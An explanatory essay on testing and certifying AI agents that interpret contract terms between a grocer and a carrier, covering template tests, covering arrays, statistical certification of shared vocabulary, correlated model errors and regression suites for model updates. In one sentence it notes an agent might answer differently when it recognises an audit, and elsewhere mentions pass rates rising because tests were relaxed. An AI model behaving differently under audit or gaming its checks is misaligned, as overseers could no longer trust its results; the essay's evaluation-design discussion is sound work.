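CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, made the testing of language-processing programs more systematic. The tester first lists capabilities the program should have, such as handling negation, and then writes templates that generate many tests for each. For example, the template "a pallet of [product], [number] minutes late" could generate descriptions of hundreds of deliveries.

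Some CheckList tests need no agreed label. An *invariance* test changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks that the answer stays the same. The carrier's agent should give the same verdict on a pallet of bread regardless of who is driving or whether the message mentions the product or the delay first. The companies only have to agree that the detail is irrelevant, which is usually easier than agreeing on a label. But an agent that consistently calls bread non-perishable will pass all of these tests.

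Templates also cover only the capabilities and products that somebody listed, and a label that fits most of those products may be wrong for others. For example, labeling every case built from "a pallet of [fruit]" as perishable would be wrong if the list of fruit includes dried figs.

Using past disputes as test cases avoids some of this guesswork. If the companies have already argued about a pallet of bread, they know that sensible people can disagree about it and that enough money was at stake for someone to complain. They should turn every dispute they resolve into a test. But a dispute arises only if somebody notices a problem and has a reason to report it. The grocer will notice a missing €400, but it has little reason to report a €400 payment it should not have received. The record therefore contains more payments wrongly withheld than payments wrongly made, and it contains nothing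 about products the carrier has not yet handled.

### Tests from a written specification

An agent can also derive tests from a written account of what a program should do. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, tried this on 90 bugs from Google's production software. The agent first works out "contracts" from the code and its documentation. These are plain-language statements of what must be true before a piece of code runs and what it guarantees afterwards, not legal agreements.

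Tufano and colleagues compared two agents that used the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and saw only the corrected code. One wrote tests directly, while the other wrote down the contract first. The researchers then ran the tests on the old, faulty code to see whether any failed. With five attempts at each bug, the agent that wrote contracts detected 63.2 per cent of the bugs and the other detected 53.4 per cent. With one attempt, the figures were 41.1 and 36.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing the contracts used 38 per cent more *tokens*, the units of text by which developers usually charge for language models.

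The agent detected the bug in 54.9 per cent of runs when its contract included the behaviour that the bug violated, compared with 19.4 per cent when the contract left that behaviour out. Part of this gap may arise because some bugs are easier both to describe and to test. When the agent missed a bug even though the contract included the relevant behaviour, it had most often chosen inputs that were too simple or written no test for something the contract mentioned.

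The grocer could ask an agent to list every condition and exception in the agreement before writing any tests, and then check that each entry has a test with a difficult input. "Every full hour" should lead to a test at 59 minutes as well as one at three hours. This method covers the text well, but it misses cases the text leaves out, such as living lettuce, which no clause mentions.

### Terms in combination

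Suppose the suite has good tests for "late", all with strawberries, and for "perishable", each with a single product. Then a load of one crate of strawberries and nine crates of tinned tomatoes arrives three hours late. The load is clearly late, and strawberries are clearly perishable while tinned tomatoes are not. But the carrier might owe €600 because the load contains perishable goods, nothing because most of it is not perishable, or €60 because a tenth of it is. These readings agree on every load that contains only one product, so single-product tests cannot separate them, but adding this mixed load to the suite would separate all three.

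Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Suppose five attributes of a delivery might matter, each with four values:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Main product | strawberries, bread, frozen peas, tinned tomatoes |
| Rest of the load | nothing, tinned beans, lettuce, ice cream |
| Delay | none, 45 minutes, 3 hours, 2 days |
| Cooling | worked throughout, failed for 10 minutes, failed for 5 hours, never switched on |
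| Cause of delay | traffic, breakdown, wrong address, grocer's gate closed |

(For a delivery that arrives on time, the last attribute is something that happened on the way but caused no delay.) Five attributes with four values each give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. *Pairwise testing* only requires the tests to cover every pair of values from two different attributes at least once. Five attributes form 10 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 pairs of values to cover. One delivery covers 10 of them, one for each pair of attributes, so at least 16 tests are necessary. Sixteen are also enough, because the tests can be arranged so that no pair of values occurs twice.

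Such an arrangement is a *covering array*, a table in which each row is a test. The US standards institute NIST shows that four yes-or-no attributes need five tests to cover every combination of values for each pair of attributes, although any one pair has only four combinations.

Pairwise testing leaves out most combinations of three or more values. The five attributes have 640 combinations of three values, and the 16 tests cover only 160 of them. The companies have agreed that frozen peas become perishable if the freezer fails for five hours, and the carrier pays only if the delivery is also late, so payment depends on three values: the product, the cooling and the delay. Only one of the 16 tests combines frozen peas with a five-hour failure, and it includes only one delay. If that delivery is on time, no test shows whether the carrier would pay if it were late.

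More tests can close this gap. For these five attributes, the smallest possible suites are:

| Combinations covered | Tests |
|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 16 |
| Every three values | 64 |
| Every four values | 256 |
| All five values | 1,024 |

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of more than two values. In the software NIST studied, most failures were caused by one or two factors, progressively fewer involved three or more, and nearly all involved six or fewer. NIST concludes that testing every combination of four to six values gives very strong assurance, though no guarantee. This evidence comes from conventional software, in which a programmer wrote each condition. A neural network's output may depend on many features at once, and language models can fail on combinations of features that they handle well separately, so the limit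 of six may not apply to them.

Each test also takes more work than these counts suggest, because a covering array lists the deliveries to try but not the correct answers. Testers can recognize a crash without first agreeing on an expected result, but to test a meaning, the companies need one for every row. They can calculate many of these from the definition and the penalty rate. However, in 12 of the 16 pairwise tests the load contains something besides the main product, so they first have to agree on a rule for mixed loads.

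The counts also depend on the companies having chosen the right attributes. An agent that confused physical spoilage with loss of market value could pass all 1,024 tests, because no product in the table separates the two.

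## Measuring how far two agents agree on a term

A test suite compares each agent's answers with labels the companies have already agreed on. Most deliveries have no such label, but the companies may still want to know how often their agents classify the same delivery differently. They can estimate this by picking deliveries at random, asking both agents about each one and counting the contradictions. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues at Microsoft AI and Wabash College, turns this into a procedure for deciding which words two agents may rely on.

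### Stimulus meaning

The procedure uses a notion of meaning from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist who must translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Quine defined the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as a pair of sets, one containing all the situations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and the other all those that would prompt dissent. The definition needs both sets because some situations, such as a poor glimpse of an animal, prompt neither response.

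"Perishable" can have the same stimulus meaning for two AI agents that represent goods quite differently, as long as they assent to and dissent from it in the same cases.

Quine also saw that people's responses depend on what they know as well as on what they mean. A local who saw rabbits nearby an hour ago may assent to "Gavagai?" when the grass moves, while the linguist sees only grass. Such background knowledge hardly affects responses to "red", but it largely determines responses to "bachelor", because a man's face doesn't show whether he is married. "Perishable" falls in between. Any agent can classify strawberries, but whether a cheese will spoil within ten days may depend on when the dairy packed it. If only the grocer's agent knows the packing date, the two agents may disagree about the cheese even though they mean the same thing by "perishable". The companies should therefore give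 both agents the packing date and any other facts the verdict depends on.

### Certifying a term

For each term, the procedure works as follows:

1. The companies draw a sample of *events*, such as deliveries. Each has a public identifier, so that anyone can look up what the agents were asked about.
2. Each agent says whether the term applies. Its verdict is "assent", "dissent" or "neutral".
3. A shared ledger records the agent, the event, the term and the verdict.
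4. The procedure counts the events on which at least one agent gave a definite verdict (n), those on which both did (k), and those on which one assented and the other dissented (c).
5. From c and k it calculates u, an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction. It also calculates the *coverage*, s = k/n.
6. It certifies the term if u is no higher than a chosen limit τ and s is no lower than a chosen floor ρ.

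For decisions that require agreement, the agents then use only certified terms. They can still use other words when little depends on them.

Suppose the companies sample 130 deliveries. Both agents give a definite verdict on 100, only one does on 20, and neither does on 10. Coverage is 100 of the 120 deliveries on which at least one agent gave a definite verdict, or 83 per cent. If the agents contradict each other on one of the 100, the observed contradiction rate is 1 per cent.

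The coverage floor is meant to stop the procedure from certifying a term on too little evidence, but events on which both agents are neutral don't count towards n. If both agents give definite verdicts on the 52 easiest deliveries out of 1,000 and are neutral on the other 948, their coverage is 52/52, or 100 per cent. The companies could also require a minimum share of *all* sampled deliveries to receive two definite verdicts.

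The ledger has to be append-only and tamper-evident, and the two companies must agree on who runs it. An arbitrator could then retrieve the verdicts and repeat the calculation without trusting either side, but would not learn why the agents answered as they did. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about systems that certify a majority vote, where two votes for the same label leave identical records even if the reasoning behind them is incompatible. The ledger would likewise show the same verdict from both agents if one called strawberries perishable because they spoil quickly and the other because they are shipped cold.

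### How many comparisons a certificate needs

Two agents that often disagree may happen to agree throughout a small sample. Schoenegger and colleagues allow for this with the upper end of a Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which a true rate probably lies:

u = [p̂ + z²/(2k) + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k)

Here p̂ is the observed contradiction rate, c/k, and z depends on the confidence required. For 95 per cent confidence, z is about 1.645.

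If there are no contradictions, the formula simplifies to u = z²/(k + z²). With a limit of 5 per cent, 51 comparisons fail (u is 5.04 per cent) and 52 pass (4.95 per cent). A limit of 2 per cent would require 133 comparisons, and a limit of 10 per cent would require 25. With 100 comparisons and a 5 per cent limit, a term with one contradiction passes (u is 4.4 per cent), but a term with two fails (5.9 per cent). The comparisons have to be separate random draws, so asking about the same pallet of strawberries 52 times would not be enough.

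Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that a certified term's true contradiction rate is within the limit with at least the chosen confidence. They say Wilson intervals guarantee this, but these intervals are approximate and don't guarantee it. An exact interval achieves at least its stated confidence whatever the true rate is, while an approximate one may achieve it only on average (Thulin 2013, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*).

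Suppose two agents contradict each other on just over 5 per cent of deliveries, so the term should fail. The chance that 52 random comparisons include no contradiction is about 0.95^52, or 6.9 per cent. The procedure would therefore certify this term in about 7 per cent of such audits, above the theorem's limit of 5 per cent. Meeting that limit requires 59 comparisons, because 0.95^59 is 4.8 per cent.

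| Contradictions found | Comparisons needed (Wilson) | Comparisons needed (exact) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 |
| 3 | 147 | 153 |

Engineers use the exact figures too. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, give the same four numbers for how many simulation runs certain nuclear safety calculations need.

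The Wilson bound is too lenient only in some cases. When at most one contradiction is allowed in 100 comparisons, a term at the 5 per cent limit passes only 3.7 per cent of the time. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, found a similar pattern in samples of 30. When the true rate is low, the Wilson upper bound is usually cautious, but its coverage can fall below the stated confidence level, which never happens with the exact bound. Since the exact bound needs only six or seven more comparisons here, two companies with money at stake should use it.

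Even an exact bound only makes any particular bad term unlikely to pass; it doesn't mean that 95 per cent of certified terms are within the limit. Suppose the companies audit 100 terms with 59 comparisons each, and the agents never contradict each other on ten of them but do so just over 5 per cent of the time on the other 90. All ten good terms pass, along with about four of the bad ones, so roughly 30 per cent of the certified terms are over the limit.

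### What the experiments found

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents that shared six colour words. Each run used 400 events for the audit and another 600 to measure disagreement afterwards. The limit was 5 per cent, the confidence 95 per cent and the coverage floor 10 per cent. To imitate the randomness of real models, the simulation changed 5 per cent of verdicts to neutral and reversed 1 per cent of the rest.

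| Difference between the agents | Terms certified (of 6) | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 3.8 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Moderate drift | 2.6 | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| High divergence | 0.2 | 40.7% | 1.8% |

Under moderate drift, where one agent used some of the words differently, disagreement fell from 7.4 to 2.1 per cent. This was because the procedure removed more than half of the agents' vocabulary, including most of the words they disagreed about, and not because they understood each other better. Under high divergence, the procedure certified nothing in 95 of 100 runs, which is the right result for agents whose meanings are unrelated.

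The procedure also rejected many terms that both agents used in the same way. In the first row, both agents followed identical rules, but the procedure certified an average of only 3.8 of the six terms. Random reversals alone made the agents contradict each other about 2 per cent of the time. A term with that true contradiction rate passes an audit of 100 comparisons only about 40 per cent of the time, but would pass an audit of 400 comparisons about 94 per cent of the time.

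Losing a colour word in a simulation does no harm, but the carrier can't calculate its penalty without "perishable". If that term fails certification, the companies could try to certify narrower ones, such as "fresh fruit" and "baked goods", and ask the expert about everything else.

The second experiment used real language models, though small ones. Schoenegger and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, to moderate online content. Each version learned from 150 examples, with a different mix of labels so that their judgments would diverge. The six terms were "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". The audit used 120 scenarios and a slightly looser limit of 6 per cent.

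Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, with contradiction rates of 0 and 2 per cent. On 50 scenarios that the audit had not used, the models disagreed 5.3 per cent of the time on all six terms and 2.6 per cent on the two certified terms. Schoenegger and colleagues report this as a 51 per cent reduction.

This evidence is thin because two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so a rate of 2.6 per cent probably means two contradictions in about 77. The Wilson bound for that result is 7.5 per cent, which is above both the 6 per cent limit and the 5.3 per cent that the models started with. The terms that failed also include "harmful" and "escalate", which a moderator could hardly do without. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on language models, but it does not test how well the procedure works on larger models or on terms in which the models' owners have a financial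 interest.

### Recertification and renegotiation

A certificate describes the agents as they were during the audit. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore propose *recertification*, in which the companies periodically repeat the audit with recent events and withdraw any term that no longer passes. In a simulation of 50 periods, they changed one agent's use of a term in period 10. When the list of certified terms stayed fixed, disagreement over those terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. Recertification removed the changed term, which brought disagreement back to about 2 per cent but shortened the average list from 4.4 terms to 3.5.

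A fixed audit schedule suits the carrier poorly because its model can change overnight. If the companies audit every January and the carrier retrains in February, the certificate may be wrong for eleven months. They should repeat the audit whenever either agent changes, even if no model has been retrained. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an industrial data platform where nothing ensured that agents used the same version of their shared definitions, so one could use version 1 of a factory's layout while another used version 2. Schoenegger and colleagues define ledger entries that name the agent but not its version. Adding the versions of the model and the definitions would show which verdicts still apply to the agent in use.

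Recertification only removes terms, so Schoenegger and colleagues suggest *renegotiation* to restore them. The agent that has given more definite verdicts on a term counts as more *entrenched*, and its reading becomes the standard. If the other agent adopts that reading and the pair pass a new audit, the term is certified again. In the simulation, renegotiation raised the average length of the list from 3.5 terms to 4.0.

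Schoenegger and colleagues call entrenchment a simple heuristic, and it would work badly for the grocer. Suppose the carrier's old model gave 10,000 verdicts on "perishable", including many that correctly called bread perishable, while the grocer's agent has given 500. The carrier's new model calls bread non-perishable, and recertification detects the contradiction. Under the rule, the carrier's agent is more entrenched, so the grocer's agent must adopt the new reading, even though most of the carrier's verdicts followed the old one. The next audit would then find no contradiction and would certify the carrier's mistake.

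Counting only the new model's verdicts would prevent this result, but the rule would still favour the busier company. An agent could also become entrenched by answering thousands of easy questions or by never admitting doubt. Even the agents that argued over sponges could defeat each other's rules with counterexamples, however much experience the other had. A signed schedule gives two companies a better standard. The agent whose verdicts match the schedule should keep its reading, and the expert should decide where the schedule gives no answer.

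The companies should also limit repeat audits. A term with a true contradiction rate just over 5 per cent has about a 7 per cent chance of passing one audit of 52 comparisons, but about a 51 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten such audits. If a failed term gets another audit, the companies can pool the new comparisons with the old ones and require more comparisons.

### When both agents are wrong

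The procedure measures whether the agents agree, and agents can agree on a mistake. This happens especially easily when a term either applies or doesn't, because two agents that both misclassify a delivery must then give the same answer.

Suppose each agent misclassifies 10 per cent of deliveries. If their mistakes are independent, they contradict each other on 18 per cent of deliveries and the term fails. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never contradict each other, so the term passes and they get a certificate even though they are just as inaccurate.

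Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that pairs of models both answered wrongly. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so over 99 per cent of the time. Accurate models had more correlated errors than inaccurate ones, so upgrading both agents may make their remaining mistakes harder to detect by comparing their answers.

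Adding more agents may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

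The companies therefore need to check some of the verdicts their agents agree on. If someone who knows the trade reviews 59 of these verdicts, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes, the same exact calculation shows with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of all the agreed verdicts are wrong. The reviewer must decide each case before seeing what the agents said, since people tend to accept an answer that a machine proposes.

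### Words in combination

The guarantee applies to one term at a time, but most decisions use several. If a payment depends on three certified terms, each with a contradiction rate of up to 5 per cent, the agents could disagree about at least one of them in as many as 15 per cent of cases. With ten terms, the figure could reach 50 per cent.

Two agents can also agree on individual words but disagree about a phrase that combines them. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of "high" and "risk", which agents might certify separately while differing on "high-risk". The grocer's and carrier's agents might agree on which deliveries are "late" and which messages count as a "notice". But "late notice" could mean a message that arrives after a deadline or a message about a delayed delivery. If a duty depends on a phrase, the companies should audit the phrase as a single term.

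A word's meaning can also depend on context, as "sensitive" does in medicine and in politics. An audit can detect such differences if its sample includes both contexts. An audit that samples only deliveries to supermarkets provides no evidence about how the agents would use "perishable" for deliveries to a hospital.

### The same verdicts with different meanings

Quine himself denied that stimulus meaning settles what a word refers to. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and a brief stage in its life. A speaker who used "gavagai" for rabbit parts or rabbit stages would assent in the same situations as one who used it for whole rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

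The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this Quine's argument "from below" and distinguishes it from his more general argument for the indeterminacy of translation. George's *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) describes that doctrine as the view that there is no unique correct way of understanding the sentences of another's language. Quine's problem goes further than the problem of quus, where a large enough sum would eventually expose the odd reading. His speakers could agree about every possible event without settling what "gavagai" refers to.

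Some of these differences could never affect a payment, and the companies can ignore them, but others matter when someone has to count. Suppose a contract charges €50 per "shipment". A lorry arrives with twelve pallets, and an auditor asks whether it is carrying a shipment. Both agents say yes, as they do for every loaded lorry, and both say no for every empty one. But one agent counts the whole load as one shipment and the other counts each pallet as one, so the first expects a bill of €50 and the second expects €600.

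Quine thought that a linguist could tell rabbits from rabbit parts only by asking questions such as "Is this the same gavagai as that?" or "Do we have here one gavagai or two?" He added that the answers depend on how the linguist translates words like "same" and "one", so they don't remove the indeterminacy in principle. But in practice, two agents that already do arithmetic the same way can report how many shipments there are. The audit should therefore ask for counts and amounts wherever the contract uses them, as well as yes-or-no verdicts.

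### Rare cases

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how often two agents disagree, but it mostly draws ordinary deliveries. If one delivery in a thousand is a living lettuce, the chance that an audit of 100 deliveries contains none is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. The companies would need to audit 2,995 deliveries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

A larger sample might not change the result. If the agents contradict each other on every living lettuce and on nothing else, their true contradiction rate is 0.1 per cent, and the term qualifies for its certificate under a 5 per cent limit. The same can happen with more common goods. Suppose bread makes up 4 per cent of the carrier's 10,000 deliveries a year and the agents disagree about all of it. Their contradiction rate is still within the limit, but if 100 of those 400 deliveries arrive two hours late, the companies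 will disagree about €40,000.

One remedy is to audit different goods separately. Liu and Kott describe a similar practice in auditing insurance claims. An auditor who can review only a small sample divides the claims into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. The grocer and the carrier could require 59 comparisons without a contradiction for bread, and another 59 for each other product on which large penalties depend. This helps only with groups that somebody has thought to separate.

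The deliberately difficult tests in the companies' suite can cover some of the remaining rare cases. The companies should keep those results out of the random audit, because the calculation of u assumes that nobody chose the events for their difficulty. Adding 50 hard cases would raise the contradiction rate and could make a sound term fail, while adding 50 easy ones could make a bad term pass. The calculation also assumes that each agent answers as it would in ordinary work, but an agent that recognises an audit might answer differently.

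## Keeping the tests and edge cases current through model updates

The carrier's next model may be more accurate on average than the one it replaces and still stop paying for late bread, because an update can correct more mistakes than it introduces. Suppose the old model classifies 9,400 of the year's 10,000 deliveries correctly. The new one corrects all 600 mistakes but misclassifies the 400 bread deliveries. Accuracy rises from 94 to 96 per cent, so a contract requiring 95 per cent would reject the old model and accept the new one.

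Each of those 400 deliveries is a *negative flip*, an input that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is

NFR = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / cases the old model got right

which here is 400/9,400, or 4.3 per cent.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured this rate for successive versions of small open models. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. The individual answers moved much more than that:

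| | Qwen3 right | Qwen3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 right | 880 | 365 |
| Qwen2.5 wrong | about 428 | about 1,327 |

The new model failed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model had answered correctly, a negative flip rate of 29.3 per cent. Dividing by all 3,000 questions would give 12.2 per cent, so a contract that uses such a rate has to state the denominator.

Both models got most of these questions wrong, and many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The loss rate was often lower where the old model was more reliable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 solved 1,196, and Qwen3 failed 31 of those, or 2.6 per cent. Even at that rate, the new model would fail 13 cases in a suite of 500 signed cases that the old model had passed.

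The companies should therefore check an update's results case by case. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, sets a separate threshold for each kind of situation. Under this method, a program searching for a better version of an agent may keep a candidate only if it does at least as well as the current version on every kind of situation and better on at least one. The carrier's new model would fail this rule because of its results on bread, however many other mistakes it corrected.

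One failed run doesn't prove that the update caused the failure. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on hard coding tasks in which a median of 13 per cent of tasks switched between pass and fail when testers changed the software around the model. The median was also 13 per cent when they reran the same agent. The carrier should rerun its old model alongside the new one to see how many verdicts change by chance.

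### Predicting which cases will break

The suite shows which signed cases an update breaks. For unlabeled deliveries, it would help to know in advance which verdicts to distrust. Sheng and Lu tested whether anything that can be measured when the models answer could predict negative flips. They used five updates and six sets of questions in general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen case that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85. On programming tasks, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same text often helped, but the gain varied between updates and was sometimes negative. No signal was best throughout, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

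These scores assume that someone already knows which answers the old model got right. The carrier doesn't know this for next week's deliveries. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of inputs back to the old model. In the best of three examples, this caught 29.4 per cent of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it caught 26.7 per cent but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because it also discarded correct answers from the new model. They picked the signals after seeing the results, so a company choosing in advance should expect worse results. Most of the signals also require a model's internal probabilities, which the grocer won't have.

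A cruder method suits yes-or-no terms such as "perishable". The carrier can run both the old and new models on last year's deliveries and have people check only the ones where the verdicts differ. Those include every negative flip, because a negative flip on a yes-or-no term always changes the verdict. In the example above, reviewers would check 1,000 of the 10,000 deliveries and soon notice that 400 of those 1,000 were bread. The method misses mistakes that both models make, and it works only if the carrier has kept the old model and the delivery records.

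### A suite that controls updates

*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a change to an agent takes effect only if it passes tests. The agent's underlying model stays the same, but the agent rewrites its library of *skills*, which are written instructions and pieces of code, as it gains experience. An edit that helps with the current task can make the agent fail at an older one.

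A language model writes eight tests for each skill, based on records of up to 64 earlier runs. There are three types, illustrated here with the carrier:

- An *outcome* test checks the result. Fresh bread two hours late should lead to a €400 penalty.
- A *trace* test checks the steps taken. The agent must read the storage label before it gives a verdict.
- A *negative* test forbids something that went wrong before, such as assuming that goods with no packing date were packed today.

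Trace tests catch faults that may not show in the result. In Yi and colleagues' illustration, an edit gives a search skill a better way to rank passages but drops the step that removes duplicates. The results look fine until a search returns duplicates, but a test that requires the missing step fails immediately. Negative tests also mattered in one experiment, where the loss on old tasks rose from 7.3 to 11.4 percentage points without them.

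Each test is either critical or a warning. When the agent proposes an edit, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the edited skill on all eight tests.
2. If every test passes, it *commits* the edit, which replaces the old version.
3. If more than half of the tests are critical ones that failed, it *rejects* the edit and keeps the old version.
4. Otherwise it asks for a *repair*, supplying the failed inputs, the expected behaviour and what happened instead. The agent gets up to three attempts, and each faces the same eight tests.
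5. If any test still fails after that, it rejects the edit.

The suite stays frozen throughout steps 1 to 5. Yi and colleagues compared this with writing new tests around each repaired candidate. Among versions admitted after a repair, 9 per cent performed worse on old tasks with the frozen suite, compared with 24 per cent with new tests. New tests written for a failing edit may be easier, or shaped by the edit's own behaviour. The gap is smaller among all admitted versions, at 6.0 against 8.9 per cent, because most edits passed without repair.

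Yi and colleagues tried the system with four methods of rewriting skills on three sets of tasks. Final accuracy on old tasks was 8.3 to 11.4 points higher with the tests than without them, while accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. In a breakdown of six of the twelve combinations of method and task set, the system eventually rejected only 12 per cent of proposals. In a separate check on 204 past changes to a public collection of skills, people later had to fix regressions in 44 per cent of the changes the system would have rejected, compared with 7 per cent of those it would have committed at once.

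All of this applies to retraining only by analogy. Editing the instructions for bread doesn't change the instructions for strawberries, whereas retraining can change any verdict, and Yi and colleagues say that changes to a model need their own diagnostics. The percentages shouldn't be expected to carry over, but the reason for freezing the suite still applies, because a retrained model that fails on bread could also score better on an easier test.

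Repair needs more caution when it involves retraining. Yi and colleagues also tested admitted skills on reworded inputs not used during repair. Skills that needed no repair passed 91.0 per cent of these tests, compared with 85.4 per cent for skills that needed three attempts. The carrier should therefore report how many attempts an update took, and the grocer should check an update more carefully if it passed on the third.

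### How much the tests cover

Yi and colleagues give a bound on the damage that an accepted edit can do. Score each old task from 0 to 1, and let Cov be the share of old tasks for which passing the tests guarantees that the score doesn't fall. Then

average loss ≤ 1 − Cov

The covered tasks lose nothing, and each of the others can lose at most 1, so the average loss cannot exceed the share of tasks the tests don't cover. If a skill supports 100 old tasks and the tests cover 86 of them, an accepted edit could break the other 14.

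Measured coverage ranged from 71 to 89 per cent, depending on how the researchers maintained the suite:

| Maintenance | Coverage | Loss on old tasks (points) | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the tests | 71% | 10.6 | 11.2% |
| Only add tests | 81% | 8.5 | 12.6% |
| Rewrite them every 50 rounds | 86% | 7.3 | 14.0% |
| Rewrite them after every update | 89% | 6.9 | 23.5% |

Between 11 and 29 per cent of old tasks therefore had no similar test. Under the bound, an edit could ruin all of these, though the measured losses were smaller.

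The covered tasks were not safe either. With the usual 50-round schedule, a covered task lost score after 4.0 per cent of accepted updates and an uncovered one after 18 per cent. Since 86 per cent of tasks were covered, they still accounted for 58 per cent of the total loss. The bound assumes that passing the tests *guarantees* a covered task's score, but in the measurements a task counted as covered if it belonged to the same group of similar tasks as some test. Yi and colleagues accordingly treat the bound as a way of accounting for losses and not as a safety guarantee. If tests wrongly clear a covered task with probability ε, the bound becomes

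expected loss ≤ 1 − Cov + ε × Cov

That comes to about 20 per cent, given 86 per cent coverage and the 7 per cent error rate they measured for tests that language models judge.

Grouping by similarity is especially risky when an ontology changes. If the groups reflect how long goods keep, strawberries and bread belong together, so a test on strawberries would appear to cover bread. A model that classifies goods by transport temperature separates them. If the carrier still calculates coverage with its old categories, it could report high coverage even though those categories no longer predict what its agent does.

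Rewriting the tests also removes protection. After the last rewrite, the tests still covered 78 per cent of the kinds of behaviour they had protected at the start. Carrying the critical tests over each time raised this to 91 per cent but added 0.6 points of running time. In a commercial agreement, the missing 22 or 9 per cent would be promises that were no longer tested, although neither company had decided to drop them. The companies can let a program replace tests that a program generated, but it should never replace a case that both companies signed.

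They should also avoid copying the system's rule for admitting new tests, which requires the current version to pass them. The rule makes sense for a single developer because it stops a badly written test from marking working behaviour as a fault. Between two companies, it would prevent the grocer from adding any case that the carrier's current model gets wrong.

### Corrected labels and changed bargains

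Sometimes the test needs to change. Someone may have typed "perishable" next to tinned tomatoes by mistake, or the companies may decide that from January the carrier will pay for late frozen peas. Correcting the mistake and recording the decision both replace one label with another, but only the decision changes what the companies agreed.

Liu and colleagues keep separate histories of changes to the requirements, corrections to the program that checks them, and improvements in the agent. Otherwise, a rise in the pass rate from 90 to 95 per cent could mean that the agent improved or that someone relaxed the tests. After correcting the checking program, they rerun both the old and the new agent to keep the comparison fair. Song raises a specification's version number only when the required behaviour changes, not when someone adds a test or replaces the model.

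These practices suggest the following rules for the grocer and the carrier:

| Change | Example | New version number for | Effect on earlier deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case | living lettuce, after a ruling | suite | the ruling applies |
| Corrected label | tinned tomatoes, mistyped as "perishable" | suite | recalculate the penalties |
| Changed bargain | frozen peas, perishable from January | agreement and suite | none |
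| Corrected matching rule | a program that rejects "Perishable" for its capital P | suite | none |

The last column gives each company a reason to choose its description carefully. Suppose the carrier has paid €40,000 for late bread deliveries when its new model starts to classify bread as non-perishable. If labeling bread as perishable was a mistake all along, the carrier can ask for its money back. If removing bread from the perishable goods would be a new agreement, the carrier can't ask for the money back and needs the grocer's consent to the change.

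The safest default is to treat every relabelling as a change to the agreement. An exception should require both companies to accept that the label never matched what they agreed, or the expert to find this from evidence that predates the dispute. The new model's verdict does not count as such evidence. Similarly, under Song's method, programs that improve agents automatically may propose changes to an agent but may never alter the criteria used to judge it.

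A test suite that is too hard to correct also causes problems. Yi and colleagues deliberately recorded faulty outputs of 60 skills as correct and then proposed the right fixes. The tests blocked 31 per cent of the fixes. That share fell to 8 per cent once the system could retire a test that contradicted a known right answer, while the share of harmful edits it missed rose only from 11 to 12 per cent. The companies' only answer key is the labels they signed, so a person has to decide whether to retire a test.

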